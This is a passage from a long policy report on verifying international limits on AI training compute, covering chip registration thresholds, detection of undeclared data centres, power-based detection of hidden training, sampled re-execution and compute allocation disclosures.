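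- New training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is banned.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup>, and many of them are free to download. Governments can't recall those, but MIRI thinks they can prevent large modifications.
- Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and the relevant ban needs approval. The developer must submit its code, data and estimated FLOP, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
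- Training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is free of oversight.

These rules leave a small gap. Sixteen unregistered H100s can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 18 days, or in a week on MIRI's assumptions, so the rules rely on developers to be honest and seek approval for the smallest training runs that require it. MIRI accepts this because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

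Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on their territory, bring it into a declared facility and register it with an international technical body. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where they exist. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, so a government couldn't explain a missing chip by saying it had been thrown away. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but small clusters might have to move into larger data centres. If inspectors couldn't establish what a site's chips were doing, the site would have to switch them off.

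The timetable is less consistent than the definitions. The treaty text allows 120 days for all clusters, but in an appendix the search for those of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take up to two years. Under the appendix's schedule, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Each deadline roughly matches how long the smallest clusters in that group would need to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Larger clusters in the group would reach that total sooner. A cluster of 9,000 chips could do so in 31 hours, yet might go unmonitored for 10 days.

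A more serious weakness is that the United States and China could each veto inspections of suspected sites on their own territory. A party can request an inspection anywhere, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. But approval requires consensus in an executive council whose only initial members are those two countries. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run their own verification efforts with their intelligence services.

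### Training spread over many sites

A cluster definition is most useful if a large training run needs a large, tightly connected cluster. Distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, weakens that assumption. Google trained early versions of its Gemini model across several data centres, and academic researchers have found ways for sites to exchange data less often. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that governments would be able to use distributed training on a large scale. In their example, someone splits a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Even if that cost 30% more, a state determined to cheat could afford it.

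A monitor concerned about runs on 100,000 chips would then also have to watch sites with 5,000. Such a site needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

MIRI's definition covers scattered chips that work together, but an inspector looking at 16 chips in an office can't tell which others they work with. Sixty-three groups of 16 have about the computing power of a 1,000-chip cluster. If scattering the work required 30% more compute, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 37 days instead of 29. The draft limits the memory of unmonitored groups to make this harder, and it would also ban research into distributed training that could take place outside monitored facilities.

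The threshold also has to fall as algorithms improve, even for a single site. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 1,000 chips would have to drop to about 37 within three years to keep catching models of the same ability. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms largely for this reason.

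Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should mainly track chips from the factory onwards and treat the search for data centres as a supplement. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Data centres are far more numerous, and in 2024 more than 80% of their electricity went to work other than AI. Inspecting them all would waste effort and mean entering buildings that run governments' classified networks.

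### Finding sites that nobody declared

Tracking new chips from the factory misses the millions already in use, and some owners will not declare theirs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting undeclared data centres or forbidden training. A government can use the first five in the table below without the suspected country's consent. The next three are kinds of inspection, which do need that consent, and the last two need chip makers to build or install special features.

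| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, waste heat | Underground or disguised sites; whether the computers inside are for AI |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and runs of any size | Whatever insiders don't know or are afraid to report |
| Power monitoring | Unusual consumption; a rough estimate of a site's computing | Small sites; computing that resembles another heavy use of power |
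| Customs records | Sudden rises in chip imports | Chips made in the country |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | The purpose of a purchase; sometimes the real buyer |
| Data-centre inspections | Number and type of chips; their use, if they keep logs | Undeclared sites; whatever the host hides beforehand |
| Chip-factory inspections | How many chips a factory could make, and of what kind | Hidden production; changes that only specialists would recognise |
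| Inspections of AI developers | Code, training records, staff accounts | Software that the developer has hidden or altered |
| Location tracking on chips | Roughly where each chip is | Older chips without the feature; chips someone has tampered with |
| Automatic reports from chips | Chips linked in forbidden numbers or doing forbidden operations | Older chips; some forms of distributed training |

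The methods work best together. A satellite image can show a building with unexplained cooling equipment, customs records can link it to a chip shipment, and an inspector can then go inside. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as a large data centre, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

Wasil and colleagues consider power monitoring plausible but unproven. It also becomes less useful quickly as sites get smaller. In MIRI's assessment, satellites and power data are very useful to foreign verifiers for sites with 10,000 chips or more. At 1,000 chips, satellites help only somewhat and power data hardly at all, and at 100 neither helps. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so a 400-chip cluster draws about half a megawatt and a 16-chip cluster about 19 kilowatts. The amount of computing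 chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years a site could do the same computing with a quarter of the power.

MIRI's researchers have disagreed about how small a site intelligence services could find. The 2025 draft says the services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100s. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart thought that a search for data centres might work above 50,000 chips and that a state could hide 5,000. Neither estimate comes from a trial, so a regime should not depend on the more optimistic 2025 estimate.

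For small clusters, the draft relies more on sales records and insiders. In other fields, insiders have exposed large frauds when the law protected and paid them. Wasil and colleagues cite the US financial regulator's programme, under which whistleblowers at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Such a programme would be much weaker in a country that could stop its engineers from contacting anyone abroad.

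Location tracking would help most with the chips themselves. A chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart thought it would take at least two years to make this secure against a capable government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for verification hardware in general varied much more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

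### How many chips are there, and how many are missing?

No government or international body publishes a count of the world's AI chips. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales by five large designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI works out the revenue from each chip model and divides it by estimated prices to get the number sold. It leaves out gaming chips.

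Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during that year. If it tripled again in 2026, it would now be near 60 million.

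A regime that watched only the best-known developers would miss most of these chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at most a quarter of those running.

Estimates of how many chips are unaccounted for vary by source. The public catalogue that Koopmanschap and Barten cite leaves about 17 million chips without a known location. Few of those are likely to be secret, since most are probably in commercial data centres whose owners would register them if the law required it. The largest sites are already well known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, for example, attributes about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to two data centres built for Anthropic.

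Deliberately hidden chips are a greater concern. MIRI's draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China (0.5% to 5% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025). The estimate is a year old, and its range is wide because outsiders know little. Even 100,000 H100s working together could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in seven hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in a month, though smugglers have presumably sold them to many separate buyers, who would have to pool them first.

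The size of the stock also limits what a count can achieve, because the same percentage error hides more chips as the total grows. Harack and colleagues' method of limiting a hidden project by counting chips needs an accurate total to start from. An error of 1% in a total of 20 million is 200,000 chips, enough for 200 clusters of 1,000. Estimates based on revenue are much less precise than that, so a treaty would need the chipmakers' own sales records.

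### Where to draw the line

A low threshold would affect many people who pose no danger. A university department or a start-up could own 24 H100s, and MIRI's draft would require it to register them and perhaps move them to another building. Verifiers would also have many more sites to check, most of them harmless, which would mean more false alarms. Scher and Thiergart grant that monitoring has drawbacks for privacy and military security, but think the risk from dangerous AI will usually outweigh them. They think watching the 50 largest data centres might be enough if technology develops favourably, but that far more than that will probably be needed.

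The number of chips at which a site must register should depend mostly on the training limit being enforced. If nobody would spend more than two years on a forbidden run, a single site would need about 40 H100s to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 400 to reach 10<sup>25</sup> and 4,000 to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP therefore gives no reason to register a university's 24 chips, but a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> would put the registration threshold close to that number. Operators could pool many small clusters, which is a reason to set the threshold lower than these figures, but how strong a reason depends on how well distributed training works.

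Registration and inspection don't need the same size threshold. Registering a small cluster places little burden on its owner and makes the overall chip count more accurate. Inspection is much more burdensome and is most urgent at sites that could complete a forbidden training run in days or weeks. Under a training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a regime could register every cluster above 16 H100s, keep permanent instruments at sites with 1,000 or more, and make occasional visits to those in between. MIRI's draft allows different checks for different sites, but still calls for every covered cluster to be in a monitored facility. A lighter regime would leave small clusters where they are, at the risk that some could join a distributed run unnoticed.

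## What can be confirmed about the work running on declared chips?

A registered chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon without any change to its register entry. Checking compliance with a rule about how operators use their chips therefore requires evidence about the computations themselves. Harack and colleagues call such requirements "computational rules" and treat them as the central difficulty in verifying AI agreements, because no state can reliably tell from outside what a rival's data centres are computing.

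Amodo gives three sample claims, ordered from least to most specific. To confirm that a group of chips does only inference, a verifier needs to know the type of work, which power readings may reveal without access to the operator's files. To confirm that the chips run one approved model, the verifier must link their outputs to that model's weights. To confirm that a training run follows agreed code and data, the verifier must check how each version of the weights was produced from the previous one. More specific claims depend more on the operator's confidential material, so checking them also requires a secure place to examine it.

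### Why training and inference leave different traces

Inference needs only forward passes through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which computes corrections to the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and an update that applies those corrections. Training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. An operator can use that energy over a longer period or do less training, but cannot train in the usual way without using it.

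During training, a chip is busy with arithmetic in the forward and backward passes, then mostly moves numbers in and out of memory during the update, so its power draw dips briefly at every training step. Training also uses memory differently from serving customers, because the chip has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Network traffic differs too, because chips that train a model together must combine their corrections at each update, which sends bursts of data across the whole group, while chips that serve customers can work in smaller, separate groups.

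In a large data centre, thousands of chips go through these steps at the same time. This causes power swings large enough that data-centre and grid operators have to manage them, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

### Reading the chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips already have counters that measure how hard they are working. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the flow of data to and from the chip. Taking the readings doesn't slow the chip down, and they contain no weights, prompts or training data. The researchers recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, then used labelled examples to build a classifier, a program that predicts whether a run is training.

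The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. In the paper's abstract, this figure covers all the runs, including disguised ones, but in the results section it is the baseline for operators who hide nothing. On undisguised work, the classifier made no mistakes on new runs when its examples included the same chip types, and it averaged 97.6% accuracy on kinds of work missing from its examples. So 98.2% is a fair estimate of its accuracy when operators act in good faith. The classifier also labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. A regulator could adjust it to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

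The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy against disguises it had not been shown. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the disguise exploited knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide and was detected at least 99.6% of the time.

A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret, but an operator will want to know what the equipment in its data centre does. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification method, so both sides can examine them, and keeping others confidential.

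All these results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator that owns the hardware controls the software the readings pass through, so it could defeat even a good classifier by inventing figures or replaying an old recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would be needed: a way of reading the counters that the operator can't alter, a signature on the readings from a key built into the hardware, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

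The problem is smaller for a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing. A customer who rents chips doesn't control the machine's underlying software, so the cloud company can read the counters itself. A domestic regulator that trusts its country's cloud companies could probably start using this method now, but a rival state could not, because those companies might be helping to hide the training.

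### Measuring from outside the chip

A verifier that distrusts the counters can measure the chip's electrical current with its own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings, at ten million readings per second, while the chip trained or ran one of 17 openly available language models or did one of 25 other things, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

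The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Most of the useful information was in fluctuations slower than 20,000 per second, and reducing the sampling rate 256-fold barely affected the results. A practical sensor could therefore be much simpler than the laboratory one.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training. They tested the classifier on each kind after building it with examples of only the others. It caught at least 99% of three kinds but only 48% to 88% of the fourth, which an extra test for the dip in power at each update raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a cheater would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same amount of training. Evading even an imperfect sensor can therefore make a breach larger and easier to find by other means.

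These classifiers need examples of training, preferably including disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided that need by testing whether the chip is doing what its operator declared. He recorded the supply current of an H200 while it idled, processed prompts and generated replies, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. When it ran continuously, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

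That false-alarm rate is less reassuring because the chip was idle for more than eight of the 8.8 hours. If each of 10,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 1,100 an hour. The test also used one small model on one chip, whereas a commercial operator serves many models under changing demand. The verifier would have to record every declared workload in advance.

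The reference recordings do the same job as the neutron benchmarks for the SS-20 and SS-25, and like them are useful only if the verifier knows that it measured the right thing. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But when the reference contained some training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An inspector therefore has to witness the recording. The recording also has to cover several days, because with a reference from a single day the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The inspector should also occasionally run some known training to confirm that the alarm still works.

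An alarm from this detector shows only that the work differed from the declaration. An undeclared physics simulation would also set it off. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself prove a breach. The method therefore suits a rule that requires operators to declare every workload, because any kind of undeclared work is then a breach of procedure.

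Few governments would allow a rival's probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examines whether a power meter outside the building could be enough. In its simulations, the meter could detect training in which many chips work in step, and hiding that training took substantial resources. Nobody has yet shown this at a real data centre with an uncooperative operator.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

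A claim that chips run "only inference" is less useful when developers train models with reinforcement learning, because part of that training is generating attempts at a task, which is inference. In the earlier example, generating the attempts took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and learning from them took 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so about 77% of the computing would look like inference.

The methods above don't solve this problem, because they look for the weight update. Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a five-second period as training only if it contains at least one complete update. If a developer generates the attempts in one building and updates the weights in another, the chips in the first building can do most of the work of improving the model without any of them being counted as training. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most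 of the rules they examine, partly because generating training data may become a growing part of training.

A specification could address this by stating where the outputs may go. If it forbids operators from feeding the outputs of "inference-only" chips back into training, the verifier has to follow the data leaving those chips, which takes network monitoring or trustworthy logs. It could instead require the chips to run one approved model with fixed weights. They then couldn't generate attempts for a model that keeps changing, although they could still write training material for a different one. Either rule would exclude some of the training uses that a plain "inference-only" rule allows, but power readings alone aren't enough to verify compliance.

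### Repeating a sample of the work

To check a finer claim, the verifier can repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. The check has five steps.

1. Commit. While the work runs, the operator saves the weights, code, inputs and outputs. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and gives the fingerprints to the verifier. A well-designed fingerprint doesn't reveal what the file contains, but it commits the operator to one version of it.
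2. Choose. The verifier then picks some segments of the work at random. The order matters, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could falsify everything else.
3. Reveal. The operator sends the files for those segments to a data centre that both sides trust. Computers there recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that these are the files the operator committed to.
4. Repeat. For inference, the computers give the saved prompts to the approved model and compare the answers. For training, they load one saved version of the weights, train it on the saved data up to the next saved version, and compare the two.
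5. Report. The result leaves the data centre, and the files do not.

For the approved-model claim, the verifier also compares the fingerprint of the weights with the one assessors recorded when they tested the model. For the training claim, it compares the fingerprints of the code and data with the agreed ones. If the operator's data are secret and the rule only restricts their content, the trusted computers can search the data for forbidden content, such as certain biological sequences.

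The sample can be small. Suppose an operator has falsified 1% of the segments. The chance that 300 randomly chosen segments are all genuine is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. So checking 300 segments has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, and this hardly depends on whether the run has 100,000 segments or a million.

Repeating a sample of the work also takes little compute. If a run of 3.84 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP consists of 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in a little over three days at 40% utilisation.

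Random sampling is much less likely to catch rare falsehoods. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of finding one, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. If one segment in 100,000 is false, the chance with 300 checks is 0.3%. Baker and colleagues would therefore add tests that need less compute and that the verifier can run on every segment, such as a test for sudden jumps in the weights.

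A successful repetition also doesn't prove that the operator did the work as described, because someone might construct records that repeat correctly but didn't come from the declared run. Baker and colleagues list several defences from earlier research. The verifier can require the starting weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, which leaves a forger little to design, and can test whether each saved version of the model has memorised the data it most recently trained on. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that they rule out every forgery. Reinforcement learning also causes difficulty here, because the model produces its training data during training, so nobody can fix a random order beforehand.

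### Getting the same answer twice

The comparison is simple only if repeating honest work gives exactly the same result, and with AI computations it often doesn't. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips add millions of numbers in whatever order is quickest. In some models, the answer to one customer also depends on which other requests the chip is handling at the time.

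Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles for inference and think that fairly simple measures can remove each of them. The operator can record its random numbers, the verifier can repeat whole batches of requests, and both can use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Google trained the first version of Gemini on machines that gave repeatable results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is about repeating inference exactly without losing speed.

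For training, a verifier could instead allow small differences and investigate large ones. In some experiments, random variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of cheating. The specification would have to state how large a difference it allows, as with the margin for error in a compute measurement.

Repeating inference also requires keeping customers' prompts, which may contain medical records or state secrets. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the prompts for only a few days, or letting large customers hold their own records and produce them on request. They estimate that storage adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data.

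### Examining secrets without taking them

Few developers would send their weights to a building that a rival controls. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, in which neither side can read the other's data. The operator supplies its files, the verifier supplies its tests, and only the results leave the data centre. The tests have to stay secret too, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

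Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could divide the security work in a similar cluster. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, so it knows they run the tests properly. The operator controls the surrounding room, watches the staff and limits how much information leaves. If only a "pass" or "fail" can get out, a model's weights can't. But a bare "fail" is hard to investigate, and each further detail the parties allow out is a possible leak. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might one day help, because they could investigate an unexpected result and then have their memory erased.

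Confidential computing, a set of security features already present in some leading AI chips, could do some of this on the operator's own machines. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, and the chip can sign a statement of which program it ran there. A verifier could use these signed statements to confirm that an answer came from the approved model, or that a set of weights came from the agreed code and data.

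These features already exist, but they have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws after selling a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An agreement between the United States and China would also require each side to trust chips that the other side's companies might have designed.

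Harack and colleagues describe an alternative that leaves the AI chips unmodified. New devices in the network would compute fingerprints of all the traffic between machines, and the operator would later reveal the matching data in the neutral data centre. Both sides could inspect these devices, which are much simpler than AI chips and don't need the most advanced factories. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. But they say many questions about the cost and difficulty at scale are still open, so several months is probably optimistic for a whole country's data centres.

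### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

A verifier can repeat declared work to show that the operator did it, but this doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Some rules don't require that. For example, if a company promises that its customers' answers come from the model that passed agreed tests, the verifier only has to check those answers. But if the chips may run only that model, the verifier also has to account for all their computing time.

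One method is to compare the time the declared work took with the time it needed. In the earlier example, 16,000 chips ran for about 70 days at 40% utilisation to perform 3.84 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Suppose the verifier believes a skilled operator could have reached 50%. The declared run then needed only 80% of the chips' time, and in the remaining 20% they could have performed another 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is just below the European Union's threshold for the most tightly regulated models, but more than nine times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The verifier can't tell from the timing alone whether the chips did extra work or the operator was inefficient.

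A power meter might narrow the gap, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden computing a meter reading can rule out. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run the declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. The most it can hide is:

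hidden operations = [(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × declared operations + Δ*E*] ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

Here *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about energy used for other things, such as cooling and idling, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation could use. A separate limit applies if the chips don't have enough spare time for that many operations.

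Suppose the operator declares 100 operations, each using between 0.8 and 1.2 arbitrary units of energy, that Δ*E* is 10, and that a hidden operation uses at least 0.5. The operator could then hide up to (0.4 × 100 + 10) ÷ 0.5 = 100 operations, as many as it declared. If the verifier repeats the declared work and narrows the range of each operation's energy use to 0.05, the maximum falls to 30. Of those 30, 20 come from the uncertainty about other uses of energy, which repeating the work does not reduce.

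Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia's A100 chip and found that, in the worst case, a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can be above 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. They also showed that an operator could actually hide at least 0.41 of capacity. With the tightest set of extra checks, which included repeating the declared work under known operating conditions, the upper limit fell from 1.16 to 0.059.

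Kimpson's other study reached its 99.9% detection rate by using the pattern of the current over time to identify the type of work on one chip. The limits here come from total energy and concern the amount of work, so the two results are compatible. A regime would benefit from both kinds of evidence.

Even a fraction of 0.059, applied to the 16,000 chips over 70 days, would leave room for a hidden run of up to about 5.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Accounting of this quality could support a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a site of that size, but not MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. For that lower limit, the verifier would need sensors with much smaller errors or full records of network traffic.

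### Six layers, and how ready they are

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification that fail in different ways. Each layer could in principle handle all of verification, from checking declarations to finding hidden chips.

| Layer | How it would check work on declared chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and results | Known flaws, and possible distrust of the chip's maker |
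| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings, combined with repeated work, show whether the declaration explains what the chips did | Wide margins of error, and perhaps millions of sensors to install |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff privately report false declarations | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
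| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the operator's help | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest. They also protect the technical layers, because tampering with a sensor or forging a training record takes skilled staff who might reveal it. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for Gemini. But Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation could reduce the number of people who know what a company is doing. AI systems now write most of the leading developers' code, so this protection is probably already weakening.

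How ready the technical layers are depends on the claim being checked and on whom the verifier cannot trust. A cloud company can already use the chips' own counters to tell its customers' training from their inference. Developers and assessors who broadly trust each other can already run private tests using confidential computing. Repeating a sample of inference or training works with existing kinds of AI chip but needs careful records, repeatable software and a trusted cluster, which rival states would have to build. To confirm that a hostile state's chips did nothing else, a verifier would need tamper-proof sensors or network devices that nobody has yet installed at scale. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, a capable state could get around all the technical layers.

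Pilots so far have had narrow aims. The UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests on AI models using security features in existing chips. That pilot examined whether one party can privately test a cooperating party's model.

Amodo is working on evidence from outside the chip. It rents out what it describes as instrumented computing infrastructure for AI security research, and it supplied the H200 for both Gargiulo and Kulp's study and Kimpson's. Both studies therefore tested the inference-only claim on a single chip model, at one company's facility. Only a much larger trial can establish whether the methods work on thousands of connected chips when the operator is trying to defeat them.

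## Can limits on AI research compute be specified and audited?

A developer can stay within every training limit and still improve its models quickly, because much of its computing never goes into a final training run. Researchers also use chips to test algorithms, write and filter training data, and increasingly to run AI systems that carry out experiments. In 2026 several proposals therefore moved from limiting single runs to limiting how a company divides all its computing power. Sensors and logs that distinguish training from inference aren't enough to verify compliance with such a limit, because the verifier also has to know what the work is for.

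### Why the target moved from training runs to research

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Its other research continued. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project added the delay to the group's forecasting model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, though he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

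While a training run is delayed, researchers keep finding better methods, so the run produces a bigger jump in capability when it goes ahead. Lifland (2026) calls this a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A rival might also steal the improvements before the developer uses them.

AI systems now do part of AI research. The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

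The effect of a research compute limit on the pace of AI progress is much less certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that they complete with a 50% success rate. In the model, the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and improving algorithms requires experiments that also use compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a horizon that doubled every four months would double every eight. The paper calls the assumption about experiments contestable. That assumption excludes from the model a runaway in which software improves itself without more chips.

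Evidence also suggests that good ideas can take little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Compute requirements doubled each year among the improvements that took significant resources, but he concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

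However, human researchers thought of those improvements, and a cap on chips doesn't limit how much people think. AI researchers run on chips, so a cap that counts the computing they run on, as well as the computing their experiments use, also limits research labour. Such a cap would probably slow an automated laboratory more than Barnett's historical cases suggest.

### What a company would disclose

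The AI Futures Project proposes a system of verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). A company regularly reports what it used its computing power for, and an independent auditor checks the report. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the system would work.

The company would first log every workload in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), along with the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also record the code and datasets. For inference, it would record the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the output later feeds into training. The log would also include the transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to retain data.

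The log would link jobs to one another. If an AI agent starts an experiment, the entries for the agent and the experiment would each point to the other. Without those links, the agent's work would look like ordinary inference, and an auditor could not easily tell that the agent was running a research project.

Chip-hours then need weighting, since an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Suppose a company spends a million hours on H100s serving customers and a million hours on a newer chip, which does the work of 2.5 H100s, doing research. Research takes 50% of its compute by raw hours but 71% in H100-equivalents. The company would publish its conversion ratios.

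Next, people and AI classifiers would sort the workloads by purpose. "Capabilities research" is work meant to make future models more capable. The proposal includes an invented example of the result and a second version in which the company has moved compute away from this research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
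| Customer service whose data feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Customer conversations can count as research because a developer may train on them, directly or after paraphrasing them. One of the proposal's captions puts the 2% inside the 19%, but the column adds up to 100% only if they are separate. A binding rule would have to be clearer about this.

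Dean and Larsen suggest publishing these shares every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category belonged to capabilities research, the chance of picking at least one misplaced project would be about 96%. At 5%, it would be 79%. Someone would still have to recognise the misplaced project from its description.

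The authors propose that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They don't expect this to stop executives who are willing to lie, or staff who conspire without the leadership's knowledge. But a chief executive who has to sign the figures would have a strong reason to check them internally first.

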